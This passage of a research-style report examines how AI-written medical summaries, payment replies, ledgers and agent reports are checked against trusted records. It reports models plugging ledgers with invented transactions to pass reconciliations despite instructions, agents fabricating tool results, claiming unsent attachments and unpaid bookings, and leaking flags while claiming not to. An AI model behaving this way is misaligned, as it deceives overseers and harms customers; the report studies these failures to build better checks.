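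Splitting the text into single claims also creates errors. One account listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that they showed no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection, although a heart ultrasound cannot detect one. Checking whole sentences has a different problem, because almost 20% of the sentences in the doctors' accounts were fragments, instructions, questions or too vague to be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the single claims. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* cites research in which some models extracted up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. An error rate per claim therefore depends partly on which model split the text.

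### What a check on the text leaves out

VeriFact checks only what the account contains. If the account leaves out a penicillin allergy, the patient could be harmed even if the records support every statement in it. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* adds that VeriFact doesn't weight facts by how much they matter for a patient's care. A wrong dose and a wrong detail about a routine scan each count as one statement.

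VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. A doctor may correct a wrong diagnosis in a later note, but the earlier note remains, and the search can return it as evidence. Copying makes this worse, because a mistake that several doctors have pasted into their notes looks like several confirmations.

The doctors' accounts included many true statements that the available notes couldn't confirm because the record was incomplete. MIMIC-III mainly contains notes from intensive care, along with reports on scans and heart tests, but the doctors had also read notes from other wards and talked to patients and colleagues. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem when a doctor adds personal knowledge to a model's draft. They think agreement on single claims could then fall from 89% towards 79%.

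*Demo* (2025) describes a system that summarises patients for meetings of cancer specialists. The system's developers extracted facts from transcripts of the meetings and asked a model whether the patients' notes supported each one. The notes at least partly supported 75.1% of the facts. The rest were not necessarily false, because some relevant records were missing and anonymisation had removed details from others.

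### Comparing notes with tables

Hospitals store much of the same information twice, in written notes and in tables of measurements, prescriptions and diagnoses. Tables have fixed fields, so checking a note against them is closer to reconciling two sets of records. In 2024 a group led by Yeonsu Kwon released EHRCon, a set of notes from MIMIC-III in which people had marked whether each item matched the tables. It mostly tests direct matches, such as whether a white blood cell count of 10.0 in a note also appears in the laboratory table.

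*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder successor, EHR-ReasonCon. Many of its items need interpretation. For example, a nurse may write "no rash" while the table records "skin integrity" as "intact". Other items describe a trend over several days or a treatment that followed a particular event. Trained annotators compared 8,042 items in 105 notes with 14 tables and resolved their disagreements with help from doctors.

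| Type of note | Items | Inconsistent with the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 3,497 | 42% |
| Doctors' notes | 2,841 | 16% |
| Nurses' notes | 1,704 | 17% |
| All | 8,042 | 27% |

People wrote all these notes, so a high rate of discrepancies doesn't prove that a language model has been inventing things. It doesn't prove human error either, because the annotators marked an item as inconsistent if the tables contradicted it or didn't contain the information, and when a note and a table conflict, the table may be wrong. Before a hospital introduces a model to write its notes, it should measure how often its staff's notes disagree with the tables. Otherwise it may blame the model for discrepancies that already existed.

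Kwon and colleagues also built a checker, EHR-Inspector. It divides a note into topics, converts phrases such as "third day after surgery" into dates, picks out the items to check, and has a language model search the tables with tools. They compared it with CheckEHR, the checker that accompanied EHRCon. A second model graded the results and accepted a verdict that differed from the annotators' if the reasoning was medically sound. The table shows the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025 and the best of the four models they tried.

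| Type of note | CheckEHR recall | CheckEHR precision | EHR-Inspector recall | EHR-Inspector precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 49% | 65% | 77% | 72% |
| Doctors' notes | 28% | 36% | 80% | 72% |
| Nurses' notes | 38% | 64% | 73% | 72% |

Kwon and colleagues define recall and precision unusually. Recall is the number of items the checker classified correctly, divided by the number of items the annotators had marked in the note. Precision is the same number divided by the number of items the checker picked out. Both count a correct verdict of "consistent" as a success, so neither shows what share of the inconsistencies the checker found. A program that picked out every item and called them all consistent would have a recall of about 73% overall, and 84% on the doctors' notes, without detecting any inconsistencies. EHR-Inspector is clearly better than CheckEHR with Gemini,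 but these scores don't show how many errors it would catch for a hospital.

Kwon and colleagues examined 100 errors from each model to see why EHR-Inspector failed. The most common cause for every model was giving a verdict too early, often after one or two searches of the tables had found nothing. In other cases, a model found the right entry, "Heart Rate", but then searched for "HR", which returned nothing. Both mistakes can make a correct note look inconsistent.

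Timing caused another group of false alarms. A note may mention an operation from ten years ago or a drug the doctor plans to start tomorrow, and neither will normally appear in the tables for the current stay. EHR-Inspector therefore removes past and planned events before checking. In a test without this step, recall rose from 77% to 80%, but precision fell from 72% to 63%. The shop needs a similar rule for its refund messages, because a ledger with no refund contradicts "we refunded you last week" but not "we will refund you next week".

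When Kwon and colleagues replaced the names of MIMIC's tables and columns with unfamiliar ones, EHR-Inspector's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 74 to 70. MIMIC is public and models' training data probably includes descriptions of it, so a hospital with its own naming scheme should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

### Turning a claim into a database query

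A checker can also translate a claim into a database query. *DOSSIER: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* describes a system that identifies the medical terms in a claim, uses a graph of medical knowledge to connect related terms, and has a language model write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database then returns the rows that prove the answer. In tests on a large collection of medical records, DOSSIER was more accurate than five alternatives.

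Searching the database has two advantages over giving the model notes. The search covers every row, so the result doesn't depend on which 50 facts seem most relevant. The hospital also doesn't have to send its records to the language model, although the claim it sends may contain private information.

The weakness is that a database will run a query even when the query is wrong. Suppose a summary gives a patient's blood potassium as 3.1 on 4 May, and the laboratory table contains these results for her.

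| Test | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium, blood | 3.1 | 3 May, 07:00 |
| Potassium, blood | 3.8 | 4 May, 07:00 |
| Potassium, blood | 4.2 | 5 May, 07:00 |

The summary has the wrong date, and a correct query would reveal it:

`SELECT result FROM lab WHERE patient = 17 AND test = 'Potassium, blood' AND day = '4 May'`

This returns 3.8, which contradicts the claim. Small changes to the query lead to other outcomes.

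| Mistake in the query | What the database returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the date and looks for a result of 3.1 | The row for 3 May | The check supports a wrong claim |
| It looks for a test called "K", the chemical symbol | Nothing | The check finds no evidence, although the table has some |
| It asks for the latest result | 4.2 | The check flags the claim, but with the wrong evidence |
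| It leaves out the patient's number | Other patients' results as well | The check may support the claim from someone else's blood test |

The first and last mistakes are the most dangerous because the check returns a real row as proof. A model without access to the records can't detect that the row has the wrong date or belongs to another patient. The checker can reduce the risk by displaying the patient, test and date next to each verdict. When a query returns nothing, the checker can run a broader one to look for any potassium results for that patient. If there are some, the original empty result may contradict the claim, but if there are none, the name may be wrong or the hospital may never have done the test.

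CheckEHR also writes SQL queries, and EHR-Inspector did much better than it with three of the four models. With the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, the difference was small enough to be chance. The two systems also differ in how they pick out items and handle dates, so these results don't show that search tools are better than queries.

### The right amount in the wrong role

Binding is especially important for payment records, which can contain an amount paid, an amount refunded, a fee, an expected date and an actual date. In *Finbot*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers customers' questions about payments and tested how much binding helps, using only invented payment records.

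In one example, a customer paid $200 and received a refund of $50, but the draft answer gives the refund as $200. Finbot treats this as a claim with three parts: a record, a role and a value. The role "refund amount" points to one field, which contains 50, so the check rejects the draft even though 200 appears elsewhere in the same record. Finbot then requests one repair. If the repair also fails, it builds an answer from the record or, for questions about policy alone, quotes the policy. If it can't do either, it declines to answer.

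The researchers created 60 wrong drafts by putting a genuine value in the wrong place. In 48 of them, the value came from another field of the same record, and in 12 it came from a different record. They also prepared 60 correct drafts, and 12 in which the two fields happened to contain the same value, so swapping them introduced no error.

| What the check requires | Wrong drafts caught |
|---|---|
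| The value appears in any of the records | 0 of 60 |
| The value appears in the right record | 12 of 60 |
| The value appears in the right field of the right record | 60 of 60 |

All 72 harmless drafts passed the strictest check. With record binding, the system caught 12 drafts, which equals the number that used a value from another record and is all that record binding could be expected to find. Nandi and colleagues wrote the test cases while developing the system, so the result of 60 out of 60 is less impressive than it looks. They acknowledge that the role check, which relies on lists of recognised expressions, still misses some ways of phrasing a date or a refund.

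A larger test ran the record checks, without the role check, on wording that the developers had held back. It used 3,240 pairs, each with a correct draft and a version with one error added. The checks blocked 570 of the correct drafts, or 18%. They also blocked these drafts after an error was added, so counting them as detections would inflate the detection rate to 82%. Among the pairs whose correct draft had passed, the checks caught 79% of the added errors, though the rate varied widely by type of error.

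| Error added | Caught, where the correct version passed |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount, fee, currency or record number | 100% |
| Wrong status | 90% |
| Wrong date | 46% |
| Wrong reason code | 31% |
| Added web link | 0% |

The false alarms may be easier to fix than their number suggests. The checks blocked 114 drafts in a separate set of 1,120 correct ones, and all 114 used the phrase "has not settled yet" about a pending transfer.

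Drafts from a real model were harder to check. Llama 3.3 70B answered 30 new questions, and the checks blocked 16 of its 29 correct first drafts. Finbot still answered 26 of the questions, because it could repair or replace a blocked draft. It declined to answer the other 4, compared with 13 before the researchers added the option of quoting the policy. Two reviewers, a co-author and a Claude model, found no wrong answers among the 26, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%.

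All this assumes that Finbot has found the right payment, but it may not have when a customer has several similar ones. In another experiment, language models played customers who gave complete, vague or mistaken descriptions of one payment out of eight. After the program asked up to two questions, its best guess was wrong 21% to 26% of the time. When it showed the customer its top two candidates and asked for confirmation, the customer confirmed a wrong payment only 2% to 4% of the time, but 30% to 49% of the simulated customers confirmed neither. Showing those customers all eight payments raised the share of all customers who found the right one from 49% to 66% with one model playing the customers, and from 66% to 81% with another. It also led to slightly more wrong choices.

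Finbot also partly addresses the problem of omissions. It lists the fields needed to answer a question, and the answer must either include each one or mark it as missing. On 60 test questions, this raised the number of complete and supported answers from 23 to 50, according to an AI reviewer. The remaining incomplete answers all passed the checks, so the list didn't cover everything. This method works best where people ask predictable questions. A hospital could similarly require every summary to mention allergies.

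### General checkers on LLM-AggreFact

Developers who want a checker for many kinds of text often test it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven data sets in which people judged whether a source supports a claim. The texts include summaries of news and meetings, and answers to questions. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags. This prevents a checker from scoring well by passing everything.

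Hobbs and Hinson report that their checker, GauntletScore, has a balanced accuracy of 88% on RAGTruth, the largest of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. This figure is for RAGTruth alone, whereas the overall LLM-AggreFact score is an average across all eleven.

An organisation needs to know both rates that make up balanced accuracy, because checkers with the same balanced accuracy can perform very differently in practice. The table compares GauntletScore's rates with those of a hypothetical, more cautious checker. Each checks 1,000 claims, 30 of which are wrong.

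| | GauntletScore's rates | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims passed | 85% | 97% |
| Unsupported claims flagged | 91% | 79% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong claims caught | 27 | 24 |
| False alarms | 146 | 29 |

A clerk would probably prefer the second checker, which misses three more errors but raises 117 fewer false alarms.

LLM-AggreFact also supplies the source with every claim. It tests whether a checker can read evidence correctly, but a hospital's checker must first find that evidence among hundreds of notes. With the same judging model, VeriFact's agreement on single claims was 18 percentage points lower when it received 5 facts instead of 50.

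### Where the misses come from

The failures in these experiments fall into four groups, which need different remedies.

| Source of the miss | Example | Usual effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: the check doesn't find the evidence | A model searches for "HR" in a table that uses "Heart Rate" | A correct claim looks unsupported | Search more widely before giving a verdict |
| Binding: the check uses the wrong record or field | A $200 payment confirms a $200 refund | A wrong claim passes | Match the record number, field and date as well as the value |
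| Interpretation: the check misreads the right evidence | A note that a patient took a pill becomes proof that the pill made him confused | Either kind of mistake | Use a better judge, and send claims about causes to a person |
| Missing records: no record covers the claim | A doctor mentions a conversation at the bedside | A correct claim looks unsupported, or nobody can judge it | Add the records, or leave the claim unverified |

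To find out which group of errors matters most, an organisation can take a sample of wrong verdicts and have someone search the records by hand. If that person finds no evidence either, the record is missing. If the evidence exists but the checker never retrieved it, the search failed. If the checker retrieved it but compared the claim with a different entry, the binding failed. The remaining errors are misinterpretations. Sorting errors this way requires the checker to keep the evidence it used for every verdict, as VeriFact and Finbot do.

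Missing records also make published results hard to compare. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), which examines automatic fact-checks of medical answers, scores the same verdicts in three ways. The first treats only refuted claims as false, the second adds claims without evidence, and the third also adds ambiguous ones. If a checker supports 900 of 1,000 claims, refutes 30, finds no evidence for 50 and calls 20 ambiguous, the apparent error rate is 3%, 8% or 10% under the three methods, respectively.

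The four kinds of failure also compound. Suppose the records cover 75% of wrong claims, the same share as for facts from the cancer meetings, and that retrieval, binding and interpretation each succeed 90% of the time, independently. If the check catches a wrong claim only when all four succeed, it catches 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 55%, of wrong claims. A judge that never misread the evidence would raise this to 61%. Keeping the original judge but extending the records to cover 90% of wrong claims would raise it to 66%.

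## Bookkeeping tests: what models do when their accounts must balance

The checkers for hospital summaries and payment messages judged existing text. In bookkeeping, a model may write the ledger itself and also receive the result of the check, so it can adjust the figures until they agree, even if they are still wrong.

### From a pile of documents to a balance sheet

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could prepare accounts from the paperwork of invented businesses. Each of the 710 bundles covers a month, a quarter or a year, and contains invoices, bank statements, contracts and similar documents as clean text, along with the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. The easiest bundles have about 8 to 12 documents and the hardest have 25 to 35, some of them irrelevant. The model must write the double-entry transactions, name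 the documents that support each one, and report a final balance sheet, which lists what the business owns, what it owes and what is left for the owners.

In one bundle, a manufacturer receives a supplier's invoice for £37,480.16, worth $49,601.24 at that day's exchange rate. By the time the manufacturer pays, the pound has risen and the payment costs $51,422.78. The model has to record a debt of $49,601.24, settle it, and enter the extra $1,821.54 as a currency loss. The information is spread across an invoice, an exchange-rate notice, a payment notice and a bank statement.

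The researchers planted a contradiction in 230 of the bundles. For example, an invoice charges no sales tax because of an exemption certificate that has expired, while another document gives the California rate of 8.25%. The right answer is to name the contradiction and leave the accounts empty.

A program assembled the bundles from human-written rules and calculated the right answers. A certified accountant reviewed 143 bundles and rejected none. Real paperwork also has handwriting, missing pages and scanning errors, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would handle it.

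### Replaying the entries

A replay check starts from the opening balances, applies the model's own entries and compares the result with the balance sheet the model reported. It needs no answer key. Suppose the shop starts the month with €5,000 in the bank, and the model records €1,500 of sales and a €120 refund. The replay gives €6,380. If the model's balance sheet shows €6,280 in the bank, the model has made an error, whatever the documents contain.

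Tumpati and colleagues also compared the reported and replayed versions with the right answer. The table covers the 480 bundles that contain no contradictions. A balance sheet counts as correct only if every section is right to the cent.

| Model | Reported sheet correct | Replayed sheet correct | Gap in points | Entries written, as a share of the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 0 | 91% |
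| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 41 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29 | 94% |

Four of the models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but then reported a wrong one. Gemini's reported balance sheets were right for 95% of the easiest bundles and 2% of the hardest.

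These models are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The dated versions range from July 2025 (Qwen) to April 2026 (Grok), and several are small and cheap. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and the others ran without extended reasoning. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do, but the ways a wrong set of accounts can pass a replay check don't depend on the model.

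A model's accounts can balance even when it leaves transactions out. Grok wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have, yet its reported and replayed scores were close. Tumpati and colleagues describe its balance sheets as internally aligned but incomplete. As in a trial balance, an omitted transaction is missing from both sides of the comparison. A bank statement might reveal the omission, as might a list of the documents that no entry cites.

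A small gap is also weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because it is only the difference between two success rates. GPT-5 got more than half of the balance sheets wrong by either measure, and in those cases its entries and totals may have been wrong in different ways.

The replay also doesn't check which documents each entry cites. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, 52% of Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger citation instructions lowered this share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing every document that wasn't relevant evidence lowered it by 26, so the main difficulty was choosing among similar documents.

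The 52% probably includes some harmless differences, because the list of documents has to match exactly. For the manufacturer's payment, the expected list contains the invoice and the payment notice but not the bank statement, which also shows the payment. An entry that also cited the bank statement would count as wrong, even though an auditor might well prefer it.

### Showing the model the difference

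Tumpati and colleagues then used the replay as feedback. When a model's balance sheet didn't match its entries, a program sent the model the difference for each section and allowed one revision. In their example, the model had submitted $48,500 in current assets (cash, stock and anything else the business expects to turn into cash within a year). The replay gave $51,300, so the message reported a difference of −$2,800. The message didn't include the correct figure or a hint about which entry to check.

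Several mistakes could produce that message. The causes below are invented.

| What went wrong | True current assets | Result if the model changes its total to $51,300 |
|---|---|---|
| It added up correct entries wrongly | $51,300 | The total becomes right |
| It entered a $2,800 receipt twice but reported the right total | $48,500 | A right total becomes wrong |
| It left out a $1,000 cash sale and also added up wrongly | $52,300 | The total is still wrong |

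After the change, the replay finds no difference in any of these cases.

Bad addition seems to have been the usual cause, because the feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets on the smaller set by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini, Qwen and Haiku. A further test used 45 bundles for which Gemini had written entries that led to the right balance sheet but had reported a wrong one. One round of feedback repaired 84.4% of them, while sampling three new answers and using the ledger to choose the best repaired 28.9%.

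For those 45 bundles, though, the program had already calculated the right balance sheet by replaying the entries, and using it would have corrected all of them. Across the 480 bundles in the main set, the same substitution would raise Gemini's score from 23.5% to 54.8%, about as much as feedback raised it on the smaller set. A business that wants correct totals can have software calculate them and keep the model's own total as a warning sign for whoever reviews the accounts.

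It would also avoid the feedback's main drawback: the models became worse at reporting contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they identified correctly fell by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. The smaller set has only 23 contradictory bundles, so these are net losses of 3, 4 and 12 bundles, and Gemini's fall was not statistically significant. With a second round of feedback, Gemini's fall grew to 22 points, which was significant, while its gain in correct balance sheets grew by only about 3 points.

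Tumpati and colleagues explain that when a model doesn't report a contradiction at first, the feedback directs its attention to differences between totals instead of to the documents. This can't fully explain the lower score, because a contradiction missed on the first attempt would have counted as a miss without feedback too. The models must have lost contradictions that they caught in the ordinary run, either because they withdrew or changed correct reports after seeing the differences, or because they reported fewer to begin with. Keeping the first answer would fix only the first problem, so the second needs a different remedy.

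Without feedback, the six models noticed that something was wrong in 80% of the contradictory bundles in the main set and named the right kind of contradiction in 72%. They identified 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the listed payments, but only 23% of the tax refund claims that the documents didn't support. They identified only 60% of the invoices whose parts didn't add up to the stated total, although a few lines of code would catch every such error.

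### A real company's books

In July 2025 Penrose, a company that sells accounting software, published a longer test called AccountingBench. The models had to close a real company's books month after month, so each month started from the balances the model had left. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes the data as one year of accounts from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. A human accountant's figures served as the baseline.

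After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Even twelve monthly errors of 1%, all in the same direction, would add up to only about 12%, so the models probably did worse in the later months than in the first.

Members of the Penrose team discussed the reasons on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in a thread that the site frontpage has copied. The models started with clean balances and eight months of earlier transactions to use as examples. They could query the data and write their own programs. Each month began with a fresh context, so the model had to look up its earlier entries and decisions. Too much text in the context was therefore not the only problem.

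The bigger problem was the discrepancies the models found when they checked. In one case, a bank account's opening balance differed from the bank's statement by more than $100,000. The models tended either to do nothing about them or to enter the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the next month's opening balance worse. The same model had written the ledger, which is normally a trusted record, and a new session could not easily tell correct entries from last month's mistakes.

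The models had nevertheless passed their monthly checks, which compared the ledger with outside statements and allowed small differences for payments in transit. According to passages from Penrose's report that readers quote in the thread, some models passed by using invented or unrelated transactions as plugs, the accounting term for entries added to make up a difference. One log contains the line "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

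Suppose the shop's ledger is €700 below its bank statement because nobody has recorded a customer's payment. The model makes the balances match by copying an old €700 supplier refund into this month's books. The books still show the customer owing €700, and they now understate the shop's costs by the same amount. If the model finds the real payment in June and records it, the ledger will be €700 above the bank statement. Recording the original €700 difference in a suspense account would have kept it visible until somebody found the cause.

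Penrose had told the models not to make plugs. A team member writes on frontpage that the instruction made plugs less frequent at first, but that the models eventually ignored it. Penrose also asserts in its report that a human accountant would never do this, and one commenter replies that bookkeepers create entries to force a reconciliation all the time. The commenter has a point, since auditors look for plugs because people make them.

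AccountingBench is useful evidence that models can pass a reconciliation by corrupting the books, but it covers only one company, so it can't show how common this is. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the best final accuracy, so typical runs may have ended further from the accountant's figures. The models, which included Claude and Grok 4, date from mid-2025 or earlier.

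### What has changed since

Current models do much better on short accounting tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared them with 12 junior accountants on four simplified tasks. The accountants scored about 37% on average. GPT-5, the most accurate model in Tumpati and colleagues' test, scored about 69%, and Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts. The tasks were well defined and took most accountants between half an hour and three hours, so the results don't show whether Opus 5 could keep a ledger accurate for a year.

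The tasks came from a harder test by Barton's employer, Mercor. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes it as 100 bookkeeping and month-end tasks at ten simulated companies. Newer models still fail some of these. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* points out that a model might notice a discrepancy early in its work and then leave it out of its final entry, or contradict it. This matters for record checks because someone who sees only the finished books would not know that the model had noticed the discrepancy. Mercor attributes 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures and 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's to reasoning, but these figures don't show how often a model failed in this particular way.

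### Letting the model decide whether to check

A model can also fail to use a check that would have helped. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated a year of books and tax filings for each of 30 invented Brazilian companies and planted two errors in each. Fixed rules could detect one error, such as a duplicated entry, but detecting the other, such as a personal expense among business costs, required judgement. AI agents then audited the filings, and their instructions mentioned that they could run the fixed rules at any time.

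The rules alone caught the detectable error at 28 of the 30 companies. The two main agents caught 58% and 53% of those errors, even though they had the same rules available. In around 40% of their runs, they used all 60 permitted steps without reporting anything.

Theodoro and Theodoro also calculated the cost of each audit by adding the expected fines for missed errors to the cost of investigating false alarms. The average was 9,140 reais for the rules alone, and 12,331 and 13,955 for the two agents. The difference between the rules and the better agent could be due to chance. Combining the rules' findings with the better agent's lowered the average to 5,073 reais. They recommend running the rules as a compulsory step that the agent doesn't control.

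However, the agents could open a file that listed the types of planted errors, and they had read it in most of the runs that the researchers inspected. If anything, this should have helped them, so it doesn't explain why they missed errors that the rules caught. But it does undermine the 5,073 reais figure, which depends on what the agent found for itself.

In later experiments without that leak, a stronger set of rules beat every agent working with the original rules. Adding an agent to the stronger rules contributed 9 real findings and 123 false ones. Another arrangement used the same model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the auditing to the rules. It cost less than the rules with an agent at 54 of 60 companies, and never cost more. Theodoro and Theodoro treat these results as exploratory. The results are consistent with the replays of Gemini's entries, which suggest that a model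 can be useful for reading documents even where ordinary software should do the calculating and checking.

### Who sees the result

When only an overseer sees the result of a check, wrong accounts pass by luck or because the check can't detect the error. A model that has to satisfy the check can also pass by changing the figures it compares. Some of those changes correct real errors, while others are plugs, entries made up to force the accounts to balance.

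Suppose a model prepares 1,000 sets of accounts and gets 200 wrong. A check flags 180 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Suppose also that, if the model sees the flags and has to clear them, it properly repairs 120 of the 180 and plugs the other 60 with entries that only make the accounts balance.

| | Only the overseer sees the result | The model has to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right accounts | 800 | 920 |
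| Wrong accounts, flagged | 180 | 0 |
| Wrong accounts that pass | 20 | 80 |

Giving the model the check results cuts the number of wrong accounts from 200 to 80, but raises the number of unflagged errors from 20 to 80. If the business has staff to correct all 180 accounts flagged without feedback, it should withhold the results from the model, because only 20 errors would then remain. If nobody will read the flags, it is better off giving them to the model, which leaves 80 errors instead of 200.

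The size of this trade-off depends on the invented numbers, and none of the tests measured it directly. Tumpati and colleagues come closest, because they ran the same models with and without feedback. With feedback, they found more correct balance sheets and fewer reported contradictions. AccountingBench had no comparison group without the monthly checks, so its results don't show how many of the false entries the checks caused. The checks almost certainly caused at least one, because the log describes finding a transaction to "make up the difference".

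A business can use different arrangements for different checks. For example, it could let the model see the replay differences but withhold a comparison of random entries with their invoices. The withheld check has to be somewhere the model can't access, unlike the file in Theodoro and Theodoro's first experiment. It also has to test something different, because rechecking the same totals would miss the same plugs.

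The model can also report any contradictions in the documents before it receives feedback. The program can store that report where the model can't edit it, keep the first version of the accounts, and list every later change. If the model only corrects a total, a clerk can probably accept the change. If it adds a €700 transaction just after learning that the books are €700 short, the clerk should ask to see the invoice.

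## Experiments comparing agents' reports with logs of their actions

An agent that handles refunds can look up an order, send a payment, email the customer and then tell a clerk what it did. The trusted record for checking that report is the surrounding software's log of every tool call (a request the agent sends to another program). The log is independent of the report as long as the agent can't edit it.

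### Matching a report with a log

Vispute and Kadam designed such a log to accompany the record in which an agent states its reasons. Three small programs write it. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another records each command the agent gives the computer, just before the command runs. The third records when files in the agent's working folders appear, change or disappear. The agent can read the log but can't change it.

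After the session, a script called the reconciler compares the logs with the steps the agent reported. It checks that every reported step has a logged call and that every logged call was reported. For each matching pair, it compares the tool name and the inputs. In Vispute and Kadam's example of a wrong input, an agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its call contained "region=Ashburn". If the search found no fault, someone who read only the report would wrongly rule out Montreal.

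For the shop's refund agent, the comparison might look like this.

| Agent's report | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up order 502 | Lookup of order 502 | Match |
| Checked the payments for order 502 | Payment query for order 501 | Wrong input |
| Emailed the customer | No entry | Invented action |
| No mention | Change to the customer's address | Hidden action |

The reconciler gives the session a score from 0 to 1, along with separate rates for invented and hidden calls. The separate rates are worth reading because an agent that correctly reports 99 file searches and invents one payment could still score close to 1.

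These comparisons don't check what a call returned. If the ledger returned €102 and the agent reported €120, the tool and the input would still match. The log contains the response, so the shop could compare results too, but it would need to match each reported value to the right field of the right response. Vispute and Kadam present the reconciler as a design and say its validation on varied workloads is ongoing.

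### Results from tools that never ran

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how often agents invent results by giving 13 models tasks that required simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. Gurram counted an answer as fabricated if the agent claimed an action or result that required a tool but had received no output from any tool. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent didn't count.

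The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open-weight model. Most models attempted 200 tasks, but GPT-4o attempted only 50, so its true rate could be as high as 7%. The rule probably undercounts. When Gurram had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same answers, it agreed with 96% of the rule's flags but also flagged many answers that the rule had not. Nobody has yet checked those judgements against human labels.

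A simpler check would flag every answer the agent gave without calling a tool. The judge's counts show that this check's precision depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Answers without a tool call, of 200 | Fabricated | Precision of the simple check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 | 29 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 | 131 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 28 | 93% |

GPT-4o-mini fabricated results in 14.5% of its answers and GPT-4.1-mini in 14%. But GPT-4o-mini often skipped the tools without claiming a result, while GPT-4.1-mini seldom skipped them and nearly always invented a result when it did.

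Much of the problem came from the software that ran the agents. An agent was supposed to write a tool request, wait for the response and then answer. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool, the model wrote the request and the final answer together. The software accepted the answer and never ran the request, so the user received the result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard interface for tool calls. Developers could prevent many fabrications by rejecting any answer that follows an unexecuted request. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

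Simulated tools don't seem to be the cause of the fabricated results. Four OpenAI models attempted 80 other tasks, once with simulated tools and once with real ones such as web search. They fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference well within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance. In most of the pairs of runs that differed, the model called a tool in one run but not in the other, so the difference arose before any tool ran.

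People who see only the answers can miss these fabrications. Three annotators compared 100 answers with short descriptions of the tasks, without seeing the logs. Gurram's main check, which uses the logged calls and their correct results, could score 85 of these answers and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. Gurram then compared those 18 with the results the tools should have returned, and found that the check was right in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two cases ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the annotators had accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool.

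A crude comparison with the log can do worse than chance. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if the agent made repeated failed calls or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 54% of those 186 tasks wrong, compared with 70% of all tasks. Withholding the same number of answers at random would therefore be expected to stop more errors, although variation between the two runs explains part of the gap. The monitor also mistook list numbering and parts of dates for reported values.

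### Bookings and attachments that did not exist

Agents that do call tools can still report work they haven't finished. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore tested three unnamed models on 12 office and customer-service tasks. The researchers read a tenth of the runs by hand, then searched other runs for the unusual behaviour they had found. Their cases illustrate how false reports arise, but can't be used to estimate how common such reports are.

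In one case, an agent told a new employee by email that the staff handbook was attached. The call that sent the email had no attachment, and two steps earlier the agent had noted that it wouldn't be able to attach the file. A program could catch this by comparing the text of the email with the attachment field.

A flight booking was harder to check because the agent had clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool returned an instruction to look at the page again to see what had changed. The agent only waited, then reported a message confirming the payment. The next view of the page still showed the payment form. After another click, the agent claimed to see the reservation details, added two flights to a real calendar as "confirmed" and told the user that the booking was complete.

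A check that looked only for the click would support the claim that the agent had paid. The check should require evidence that the payment went through, such as a confirmation page in the tool's response. The calendar would not help, because the agent had written the false entries there.

In a refund case, an agent recognised that it mustn't tell a customer about the internal risk flags on her account. It then included the flags in a message to her, and noted afterwards that it had informed her "without revealing internal risk flags". The log contains the message, but because the agent claimed to have left something out, a checker would have to search the whole message for the confidential fields.

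### Answering without looking

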